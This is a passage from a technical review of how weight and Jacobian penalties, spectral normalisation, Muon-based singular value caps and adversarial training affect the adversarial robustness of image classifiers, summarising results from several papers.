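They argue that weight decay shrinks the matrix in all directions and so may discard information about the input. They compared the spectral norm penalty with weight decay on four combinations of network and image collection, measuring test accuracy on unaltered images. With batches of 4,096 images, the spectral norm penalty gave higher accuracy in all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With batches of 64, each method did better in two.

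The penalty adds the layers' squared norms, while the layer-product bound multiplies the norms. Reducing every norm by 10 percent lowers the sum by 19 percent at any depth, but lowers the product by 41 percent for five layers and 65 percent for ten. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* that the same penalty strength had different effects on networks of five and ten layers.

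Their alternative gives each layer a learned limit $c_\ell$ and scales down any row of the weight matrix whose absolute entries add up to more than $c_\ell$. The loss includes a multiple of the product of all the limits. A layer's norm is its largest such row sum when input and output changes are both measured in the maximum norm, so this product is a Lipschitz bound for the network in that norm.

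They compared the method with weight decay on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. The autoencoders reconstructed MNIST digits as maps of the distance to the digit's outline. The table gives the squared Jacobian norm at the training data.

| Training | Mean squared norm | Largest squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.021 | 23.658 |
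| L2 penalty | 1.020 | 21.181 |
| L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | 1.016 | 17.361 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 1.009 | 9.419 |

The means are within about 1 percent of each other. The Lipschitz penalty lowered the largest squared norm by 60 percent, and the L2 penalty lowered it by 10 percent. Liu and colleagues also perturbed the code with a one-step attack. Compared with no penalty, the Lipschitz penalty reduced the average change in the reconstructed distances from 0.06 to 0.03 and the largest change from 0.34 to 0.16. They did not report this attack for the L1 and L2 networks, so these results do not show whether the Lipschitz penalty protects better than weight decay.

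### Spectral normalisation

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm throughout training. With ReLUs between the layers, this makes the layer product 1. They developed the method for a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones.

Applying the method to a trained ReLU network without biases would only rescale its logits, so the method can affect robustness only by changing what the network learns during training.

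Miyato and colleagues prefer spectral normalisation to normalising the rows of the matrix, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values. Under that constraint, a layer passes on the most signal along one direction when it has only one nonzero singular value. In the example matrix, the squares add up to 10.25, so three equal singular values would each be 1.85, while a single nonzero one would be 3.20. Row normalisation therefore favours layers that use few features. Spectral normalisation doesn't limit how many singular values can be large.

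For convolutional layers, both this method and the spectral norm penalty only approximate the norm. A convolution slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across the picture. Its full matrix is huge, so both methods rearrange the kernel into a small matrix and use that matrix's norm, which can be too low. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) adds neighbouring values. As a matrix with one row, it has norm 1.41, but it doubles a long constant signal, so the layer's true norm is close to 2. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the true norm can be three times that of the small matrix, so ten such layers normalised to 1 could have a layer product of about 59,000.

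### Caps for the Muon optimiser

Muon is an optimiser that treats each update as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1 before multiplying by the learning rate $\eta$. An update with singular values 3, 1 and 0.5 becomes one with 1, 1 and 1. No step can therefore change the spectral norm of the weights by more than about $\eta$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the norm $w$ stops growing at the latest when

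$$w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w + \eta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Under Adam, no such ceiling exists, because the spectral norm of the update has no fixed limit. Where the ceiling does exist, it is very high at ordinary decay strengths, such as 2,000 per layer with $\lambda = 0.0005$.

Newhouse and colleagues enforce much lower limits. Their spectral hammer resets the largest singular value to the limit at each step. It can't guarantee the limit, because several singular values may exceed it at once, as in the table above. The hard cap cuts down all of them. Their soft cap approximates this with two polynomials that need only matrix multiplications:

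$$\sigma \;\to\; p_2(p_1(\sigma)), \qquad p_1(x) = x - \alpha x^3, \qquad p_2(x) = x + \alpha x^3 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the soft cap changes singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 to 1.87, 0.99 and 0.50. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the largest would drop to 0.30, far below the one that started at 1. The soft cap therefore suits weights that start near the limit and change little per step. They prove that with Muon there is always a smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the norm within the limit.

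In a sweep of 1,600 small networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, both weight decay and spectral normalisation achieved a lower loss for a given Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. Among the methods combined with Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within 1 percent of the accuracy of plain weight decay, and their Lipschitz bounds were smaller.

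Ordinary self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse and colleagues changed the transformer's design. They divided the dot products between tokens by the token dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, replaced the sums in the residual connections with weighted averages, and removed the normalisation layers. They trained language models with 145 million weights and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. The limits in the table use a spectral norm adjusted for the shape of the matrix, and accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

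| Limit per matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | None | None | 39.4% |
| 1 | Spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | Hard cap | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| 8 | Soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 8 | Spectral normalisation | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| 16 | Spectral normalisation | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. A bound of 10 cut accuracy almost in half, and the model that matched the standard accuracy has a bound too large to be meaningful in practice. Its real sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. Its largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Smaller models did better, and a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on Shakespeare.

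These bounds measure the change at the most affected token. Newhouse and colleagues attacked only the pair of CIFAR-10 networks described under SGD and adaptive optimisers, not the language models.

### Muon in adversarial training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared Muon with SGD and AdamW on CIFAR-10, training each network for 100 epochs on images perturbed by maximum-norm attacks. Each entry below gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under a maximum-norm attack of 8/255.

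| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

Muon was the most robust on the two wide convolutional networks, and SGD was the most robust on the other three. AdamW hardly trained the vision transformers under these settings, so its results there reflect failed training. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 trained with SGD kept 22.2 percent accuracy under a maximum-norm attack, compared with 19.0 percent for Muon and 7.6 percent for AdamW.

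Muon's ceiling on the weight norms cannot explain these results. Yan and colleagues trained three of the networks against two kinds of attack and tracked the largest spectral norm of any layer during training. It stayed between about 1 and 55 for all three optimisers, while the ceiling was about 2,200. They also derive a margin certificate from the ceiling, but present it as a structural statement, not a usable guarantee. Even for a two-layer network with a ceiling of 2,000 per layer, it would certify a Euclidean radius of 0.5 only for margins above 2.8 million.

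Networks with smaller measured norms are not always more robust either. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW produced the smallest layer norms but the least robust network, with 36.5 percent accuracy under the worse of the attacks, compared with 40.4 percent for SGD and 39.3 percent for Muon.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the balance among the singular values matters more than their size. They measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in each layer of that network. The average stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but rose to about 50 with AdamW within 30 epochs. Comparing three optimisers can't show that the ratio causes the difference, because AdamW changes many other things too.

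### Smaller layer norms with less robustness

The main evidence against controlling layer norms comes from *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021). Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to compare weight decay, singular value clipping (a hard cap on the true singular values of the convolutions) and their own method, norm decay. Norm decay penalises a layer's largest sum of absolute weights over any row, or over any column, of its full matrix. They computed these sums directly from the kernel, which was up to 14,000 times faster than computing the spectral norm.

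They attacked the finished networks using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255 in the maximum norm, because attacks of 4/255 or more reduced the accuracy of every network to about zero. The table shows accuracy under attack for the strongest setting of each method.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay 0.01 | Clipping at 0.5 | Norm decay 0.01, columns | Norm decay 0.01, rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
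| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

All 16 networks were less robust than their unpenalised counterparts, by 1.8 to 17 points. Weight decay at this strength nevertheless raised accuracy on unaltered images in all four designs, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Of the other 48 networks, which had milder settings, 22 were more robust than their unpenalised counterparts. Clipping at 1.5 raised the ResNet-18's robustness from 37.0 to 43.2 percent. Liang and Huang report one figure per setting, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

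They also trained the four designs with three forms of adversarial training and compared the layer norms, measured by the largest row sum. The robust networks' norms were similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, especially for ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

Liang and Huang suggest that a penalised network may have to become steeper around the images to stay accurate. They measured the norms of layers rather than the Jacobian at the images, so they did not test this. Layer norms are a poor substitute here because the residual designs normally have batch normalisation. Robustness did fall, but these experiments don't show whether the Jacobian norm rose or fell with it.

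A network whose layers have strictly limited singular values did poorly in one further test. Liang and Huang attacked a published network in which every convolution is orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. It classified 72.2 percent of unaltered images correctly and 8.4 percent under a maximum-norm attack of 8/255, compared with about 59.5 percent for the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

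### A robust network with an arbitrarily large constant

Liang and Huang also show theoretically that the first two steps can fail in the usual argument from large layer norms to poor robustness. In that argument, large layer norms give a large global Lipschitz constant, which gives large local constants around the images. The large local constants make the outputs change sharply there, which changes predictions.

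For the first step, they prove that the layers of a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. A simple example is a network that multiplies the input by 1,000, applies a ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies another ReLU, so its output is always 0.

Their argument against the second step assumes that the classes are separable. Any two inputs with different labels must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, where $\epsilon$ is the attack distance, so that the balls of allowed perturbations around them do not overlap. They argue that a reasonable attack does not change the label people give a picture, so no picture can lie in the balls of two different classes. Earlier measurements also found the CIFAR-10 training and test images well separated, but the assumption covers every image that could occur.

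Under this assumption, for almost any non-linear activation function, there is a network that classifies every input correctly under every allowed perturbation. Such networks can have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose the input 0 has label 0, the input 1 has label 1, and the network predicts label 1 if its output exceeds 0.5. Compare these two networks:

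$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 1000\max(0, x-0.5) - 1000\max(0, x-0.501).$$

The two networks have global Lipschitz constants of 1 and 1,000. But $g$ is steep only between 0.5 and 0.501, where there is no data, so in both networks the prediction changes at a distance of about 0.5 from each data point.

The theorem therefore disproves the claim that a large global constant or large layer norms make a network vulnerable. The margin certificate still holds, and the theorem does not show which networks training produces.

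It also does not refute the use of the pointwise Jacobian norm, which at both data points is 0 for $g$ and 1 for $f$. But in this example the norm does not indicate how far an input must move before the prediction changes, because that distance is almost the same for both networks.

### Concentration in a few directions

The spectral norm penalty and the caps make the singular values more equal, while spectral weight decay makes them less equal. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied whether networks are easier to attack when a few rows or singular values account for most of the size of a weight matrix. They call such a matrix compressible because one can remove the other rows or singular values with little loss.

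Suppose the $k$ largest singular values of an $h \times h$ matrix make up a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the sum, and the $k$-th is $1-\beta$ times the largest. They prove that

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

For a fixed Frobenius norm, the bound grows as the matrix becomes more concentrated in a few singular values. The example matrix has a Frobenius norm of 3.20 and a spectral norm of 3, and the bound with $k = 1$ is 3.70. If its three singular values were equal and the Frobenius norm were the same, the spectral norm and the bound would both be 1.85.

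Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, using a nuclear-norm penalty of increasing strength. They rescaled the first weight matrix at every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer's output.

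Robustness fell similarly with other ways of concentrating the weights, in residual networks and vision transformers, and after adversarial training. The ratio of robust to ordinary accuracy fell too, so lower ordinary accuracy does not explain the effect. In fully connected networks, concentrating the weights also made it easier to find universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool the network on many images. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights reduced robustness to ordinary attacks but did not make universal perturbations easier to find.

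Fixing the Frobenius norm isolates the effect of concentration, but a penalty in normal use also shrinks the weights. After the ten steps of spectral weight decay described above, the example matrix is fully concentrated, yet its spectral norm has dropped from 3 to 2. Barsbey and colleagues saw both effects with an ordinary penalty that removes whole rows. Shrinkage and concentration had opposite effects on robustness, and at high penalty strengths the effect of concentration was larger, so robustness fell. Some earlier studies found that sparser networks are more robust, while others found that the result depends on the degree and type of sparsity.

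The outcome for spectral weight decay itself is unknown. Andriianov and colleagues developed it to make language models easier to compress, and they report robustness only to wrong training labels. With 60 percent of the MNIST training labels replaced at random, it gave up to 17.8 percentage points more test accuracy than ordinary weight decay. In a language model with 500 million weights, it allowed compression by a factor of 1.89 with a 4 percent rise in loss, compared with 1.14 after ordinary decay.

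It worked poorly with Muon, where reducing the rank raised the loss steeply. Andriianov and colleagues suggest that Muon's training dynamics may oppose this concentration, which is consistent with Muon giving every direction of an update the same size.

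## Penalties on the Jacobian, and adversarial training

Weight decay and the caps on singular values act on the weights and affect the Jacobian only indirectly. A more direct method adds the Jacobian norm at the training images to the loss. This makes the norm harder to interpret as an indicator of robustness, because training lowers it through whatever change to the weights raises the rest of the loss least, whether or not that change moves the decision boundary away from the images.

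### The Frobenius penalty and the spectral penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Frobenius norm. If $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training image $x_i$, their loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \|J(x_i)\|_F^2}.$$

Hoffman and colleagues penalise the average squared norm instead, which they estimate from one random direction $u_i$ among the $k$ logits per image:

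$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda k\,\|J(x_i)^\top u_i\|_2^2\Big].$$

The squared penalty pulls less strongly as the Jacobians shrink, while the square root in the first loss keeps the pull constant.

A spectral penalty replaces the Frobenius norm with the largest singular value. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|J(x_i)\|_2^2$ for each image and computes the norm by power iteration. Johansson and colleagues penalise the norm without squaring it.

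The Frobenius and spectral norm penalties differ most when a Jacobian has one large singular value and many small ones. Suppose the Jacobian of a network with 100 logits has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. Its squared Frobenius norm is 199, and its squared spectral norm is 100.

| Change to the singular values | Squared Frobenius norm | Squared spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | 100 |
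| Halve the largest | 124 | 25 |
| Halve the 99 small ones | 124.75 | 100 |

The Frobenius penalty falls by almost the same amount for both changes, although only the first reduces the worst-case sensitivity. The spectral penalty falls only for the first. It is less effective when many singular values are nearly equal, because each step lowers one of them and another then becomes the largest. Real Jacobians can be like this. The CIFAR-100 network mentioned under power iteration has an average stable rank of 32, and at that stable rank the largest singular value contributes only 3 percent of the squared Frobenius norm.

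### Differentiating through the Jacobian

The penalty contains derivatives with respect to the input, and a training step needs the penalty's derivative with respect to the weights, so the software differentiates twice. It runs the network forward, runs a backward pass to compute $J^\top u$ while recording every operation, and then runs a second backward pass through all the recorded operations to compute the weight gradient.

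Penalizing the exact Frobenius norm of the Jacobian takes one recorded backward pass per logit. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) started from a spectral penalty but rejected it because it required a singular value decomposition for every image. They switched to the Frobenius norm, then reduced the computation by treating the input of each layer as fixed and picking one random logit per image, which adds one gradient calculation per image.

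Jakubovitz and Giryes save time by applying the penalty only in a second phase, after ordinary training has finished. On MNIST this also gave slightly higher accuracy than using the penalty from the start (98.44 percent versus 98.35 percent) and slightly more robustness.

Power iteration makes the spectral penalty practical to compute. If $u$ and $v$ are the singular vectors for the largest singular value, the derivative of $\|J\|_2$ with respect to the weights equals the derivative of $u^\top J v$ with $u$ and $v$ held fixed, because $u$ and $v$ already maximise this product and small changes in them have no first-order effect. According to Roth and colleagues, the penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD.

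In a ReLU network, a penalty at the training images acts on the linear pieces that contain them and changes neighbouring pieces only through shared weights. For the small network with three hidden units, $u^\top J v = u^\top W_2 D W_1 v$, and at (1, 0.999) the mask $D$ removes the third unit, so that unit's weights get no gradient from the penalty. The biases get none either, because they affect the Jacobian only through the mask. But the third unit switches on just above this input and raises the norm from 3.414 to 4.

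### Accuracy on new images

Much of the evidence for Jacobian penalties concerns accuracy on unaltered images. Sokolić and colleagues explain that a small Jacobian norm near the training images should help because it increases $\gamma$, the minimum distance from a training image to the decision boundary. Suppose balls of radius $\gamma/2$ cover all the images that can occur. A new image in the same ball as a training image with the same label is then within $\gamma$ of it and gets the correct label. A larger $\gamma$ means fewer balls are needed, so the same training set covers them better. If the images fill a $k$-dimensional surface, doubling $\gamma$ divides the resulting bound on the generalisation error by $2^{k/2}$, which is 32 for $k = 10$.

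One experiment compared the Frobenius penalty with weight decay on a small convolutional network, with the strength of each chosen on separate images. LaRED is a collection of depth images of hand gestures.

| Data | Training images | Weight decay | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 97.59% | 98.20% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| LaRED, same people | 2,000 | 61.40% | 63.56% |
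| LaRED, same people | 50,000 | 97.18% | 97.54% |
| LaRED, new people | 50,000 | 45.12% | 46.78% |

The penalty was better in every row. The gap narrowed with more training data on MNIST and on the same people in LaRED. Adding the penalty to a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation raised accuracy from 60.86 to 66.15 percent with 2,500 training images and from 87.44 to 88.95 percent with 50,000.

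Another of their experiments shows that measuring the norm at test images can make more accurate networks look worse. They trained fully connected networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, rescaling the rows of each weight matrix to length 1 and using no penalty. Deeper networks were more accurate on test images. The largest spectral norm at the training images fell with depth, but the largest norm at the test images rose.

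Johansson and colleagues compared four penalties in five runs each. They used a 16-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a much smaller one for KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm of the Jacobian | 90.20% | 96.61% | 91.10% |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 90.21% | 96.39% | 91.00% |
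| Spectral norms of the layers | 89.37% | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Weight decay | 89.94% | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| None | 88.59% | 94.36% | 90.35% |

The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 are between 0.6 and 0.8 points, so the differences between the four penalties there may be noise. On KMNIST, where the deviations are about 0.1 for most methods, both Jacobian penalties clearly beat weight decay and the penalty on the layers.

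Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, avoids the double differentiation by penalising each layer separately. If $\phi'(z_i)$ is the slope of the activation function at unit $i$ and $W_i$ is the row of weights leading into that unit, the penalty for one layer is

$$\sum_i \phi'(z_i)^2\,\|W_i\|_2^2 .$$

The penalty's term for each layer is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian. For the first layer of the small ReLU network at (1, 0.5), the two units that are on contribute 1 and 2, and the third contributes 0, so the term is 3. Weight decay sums over all three rows and gives 4. The full penalty averages over the layers, so, like the penalty on the layers' spectral norms, it does not control their product.

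Martnishn ran 960 experiments with small fully connected networks on images, text, tables and heart recordings. Average accuracy was 76.70 percent with DREG, 76.37 percent with weight decay and 76.27 percent with no penalty. DREG's gain over weight decay is statistically significant ($p = 0.031$), but its gains over dropout and spectral normalisation are not. Martnishn concludes that the advantage is greatest when data are scarce. The largest gain over the average of the other methods, 1.29 points, came on the smallest training set, which had 3,500 images, but there was no gain with 5,600 restaurant and shop reviews.

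Neither Sokolić's nor Martnishn's experiments include adversarial attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to them. With a smooth activation such as tanh, training can also lower the DREG penalty by pushing units into the flat parts of the activation, which reduces the gradient without necessarily moving the decision boundary.

### Attacks on networks trained with a penalty

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured both the norm and robustness on MNIST. To measure robustness, they used DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its image and averaged the result over images. For adversarial training, they used the one-step fast gradient sign method.

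| Training | Frobenius norm, original images | Frobenius norm, attacked images | Relative perturbation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 | 20.7% | 99.08% |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 | 22.4% | 99.03% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 34.2% | 98.44% |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 36.3% | 98.00% |

The penalty reduced the norm at the original images by a factor of 4.4, but the perturbation needed to change the label grew only by a factor of 1.7. If the margins had stayed the same and the network were linear, the two factors would be about equal. The smaller growth in the perturbation must therefore come from smaller margins, a network that is steeper further from the images, or both. Adversarial training, by contrast, made the network slightly more robust and lowered the norm at the attacked images by 24 percent, but left the norm at the original images unchanged.

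On CIFAR-10 the penalty raised the relative perturbation found by DeepFool from 1.21 to 3.42 percent, with no loss of accuracy. One-step adversarial training alone reached 1.23 percent, and the two methods together reached 6.03 percent. These figures are upper limits, because DeepFool may miss a smaller perturbation. The study's other two attacks were the fast gradient sign method and one that changes a few pixels at a time, neither of which is a strong test.

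Johansson and colleagues used stronger attacks, on KMNIST and FashionMNIST with a maximum-norm limit of 32/255. They ran two forms of PGD, the standard one and one that maximises the change in the predicted probabilities, as well as Square, which uses no gradients. Networks trained with the spectral penalty lost the least accuracy under both forms of PGD on KMNIST, but every method except weight decay did best on some combination of data and attack.

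They also measured how far each image was from the decision boundary by trying random points on spheres of increasing radius. On KMNIST, all the penalties gave similar distances but different accuracy under attack, and weight decay gave large distances but poor protection. This fits the fact that, in high dimensions, the boundary can be much farther away in random directions than in the worst-case direction.

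Tsyganov and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with four penalties: the squared Frobenius, spectral, infinity and two-to-infinity norms of the Jacobian. The infinity norm measures changes by their largest entry, and penalizing the two-to-infinity norm limits the effect of any single pixel value. They attacked the networks with two steps of PGD, using perturbations with a maximum norm of 2/255.

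On TinyImageNet, accuracy under this attack was 20.2 percent without a penalty, 20.7 percent with the Frobenius penalty, 20.0 percent with the spectral penalty and 19.7 percent with the infinity penalty. Only the two-to-infinity penalty clearly improved accuracy, to 23.4 percent. On CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy under attack from 11.7 to 14.5 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the Frobenius penalty.

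Roth and colleagues had expected a spectral penalty to protect better than a Frobenius one, because the strongest attack exploits the largest singular value. These results do not support that, but the comparison is not quite even. The spectral penalty used only three matrix-vector products per step, too few to isolate the largest singular value at a stable rank near 30, while the two-to-infinity penalty used five. The attack is also much weaker than the usual test, since it allows only a quarter of the distance and takes two steps. Tsyganov's team reports stable ranks but no norms, so the results do not show whether each penalty lowered the Jacobian's spectral norm.

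### Adversarial training as a penalty on the norm

Adversarial training does not mention the Jacobian, but under certain conditions it penalises the Jacobian norm. Roth and colleagues prove this for training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits:

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 .$$

If the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$ lies in one linear piece of a ReLU network, the logits change by exactly $J\delta$, and the largest possible change has norm $\epsilon\|J\|_2$. The loss therefore contains a spectral penalty of strength $\lambda\epsilon$. In the small network at (1, 0.5) with $\epsilon = 0.1$, this maximum is $0.1 \times 3.414 = 0.341$.

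The attack also finds the maximum in the same way as power iteration does. The gradient of $\|J\delta\|_2$ with respect to $\delta$ is $J^\top J\delta/\|J\delta\|_2$. If the attacker takes a very large step in this direction and then projects back onto the ball, the old $\delta$ no longer matters, and the new one is

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \epsilon\,\frac{J^\top J\delta}{\|J^\top J\delta\|_2}.$$

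This is one round of power iteration with the result scaled to length $\epsilon$.

The theorem also covers attacks whose input change is measured by the sum of absolute values or the maximum norm, and the output change can be measured by either of these or by the Euclidean norm. The penalty is then the matching norm of the Jacobian. For maximum-norm attacks, the usual kind on CIFAR-10, this is not the spectral norm.

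The proof has three conditions:

1. The ball of allowed perturbations stays inside one linear piece.
2. The step size of the attack tends to infinity.
3. The attack maximises the distance between the logits of the original and the perturbed image.

In the small network at (1, 0.5), the first condition holds up to a distance of 0.5. In a large network the nearest border is usually much closer, so the theorem covers only tiny perturbations. Roth and his co-authors argue that the result still holds approximately as long as the Jacobian changes little within the ball.

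The third condition excludes standard adversarial training, where the attack raises the cross-entropy loss. This attack pushes the correct logit down and the others up, instead of moving the logits as far as possible in any direction. In the small network at (1, 0.5), with the first label correct, the gradient of the logit difference is (2, 0), so the attack moves the input along (−1, 0). This is about 22 degrees from the direction of greatest stretch, (−0.924, −0.383). Standard adversarial training targets changes that can alter the label, while a spectral penalty also counts changes that raise all the logits together.

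### Singular values and linearity after adversarial training

Roth and colleagues tested the connection on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training with ten attack steps, the spectral penalty at the data, and Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' spectral norms. They set the strengths of the two penalties so that accuracy on unaltered images was about the same as with adversarial training.

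They computed all the singular values of the Jacobian at 200 test images. Adversarial training and the spectral penalty reduced the singular values substantially, but the penalty on the layers had almost no effect. For all four training methods, the perturbations found by the attack lined up closely with the directions of the largest singular values.

These Jacobians are taken at the last hidden layer, not at the logits. The logit Jacobian also includes the final weight matrix, so its norm could fall by less if the final weights grew.

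They then perturbed each image in random directions and in the direction of an attack, and measured how far the network departed from its linear approximation. After adversarial training or the spectral penalty, the network stayed nearly linear up to the attack distance used in training, and the largest singular value remained low throughout. In the ordinary network, the largest singular value rose steeply around the image. The norm at an image is thus a much better indicator of the network's behavior in the surrounding ball after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

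Adversarial training and the spectral penalty also enlarged the linear pieces around test images, but not those around random inputs far from the data. This is the main difference from weight decay or a cap, which constrain the network everywhere.

The two methods gave equal robustness to the attacks, and both did much better than ordinary training. The penalty on the layers gave little protection. Here a network with a penalty on the indicator did keep its robustness under an iterated attack of the kind used for training. The attack took only ten steps, although the authors report that more steps did not change the conclusions. It also relied on gradients, so it could miss vulnerabilities that a gradient-free attack such as Square might find.

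The link to power iteration may also explain why one-step adversarial training protects poorly, as in the MNIST table above. A single step uses only one backward pass, which generally does not find the input direction that the network stretches most.

### Local constants and robust accuracy across training methods

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether robust networks have to be less accurate. They first measured the maximum-norm distance between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual attack distance of 0.031 (8/255).

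They prove that such a separation allows a perfect classifier. Huster and colleagues' cone function does this for the training points, and the new version does it for every possible image. If images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, let the score for class $i$ be the distance to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by $r$, and predict the class with the lowest score. Each score has a local Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$, so a perturbation of up to $r$ changes each score by at most 1. This cannot reverse the gap of at least 2 between the correct class and the others.

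They then tested how close real training methods come to this. For each test image, they used ten steps of a PGD-like method to search the ball of allowed perturbations for the largest ratio of output change to input change, and they averaged these ratios over the images. They measured the input change in the maximum norm and the output change as the sum of absolute changes. This is a stricter test than the pointwise Jacobian norm because it covers the whole ball, although the search may miss the steepest place.

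They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and four other methods, some at several strengths:

- Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
- Locally linear regularisation penalises departures from linearity around the image.
- Robust self-training (RST) mixes the losses on unaltered and attacked images.
- TRADES adds to the ordinary loss a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. This resembles the loss in the theorem above.

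The CIFAR-10 results are for a ten-step PGD attack with a maximum norm of 0.031.

| Training | Local constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
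| RST, strength 2 | 23.80 | 83.87% | 41.75% |
| RST, strength 1 | 23.15 | 84.61% | 40.89% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 3$ | 22.42 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| RST, strength 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks with lower local Lipschitz constants are mostly more robust. Over all ten networks, the rank correlation between a low constant and high accuracy under attack is 0.68, where 1 means identical rankings. But most of this correlation comes from the difference between the seven networks trained on attacked images and the other three. Among those seven, the correlation is only 0.11. For RST, a lower constant even coincided with lower accuracy under attack.

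The constant alone does not determine accuracy under attack. In the table, the constants for gradient regularisation and TRADES with $\beta = 1$ differ by less than 2 percent, but TRADES kept twice as much accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with fewer classes, gradient regularisation had a smaller constant than TRADES with $\beta = 1$ (887 versus 2,145) but lower accuracy under attack (62.1 versus 79.9 percent).

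One likely reason is the margin, which the study does not report. Another is that the ten-step search may have missed steep places around images where gradient regularisation had flattened the loss. In the first case the measured constant would be correct but incomplete as an indicator of robustness, and in the second it would be too low.

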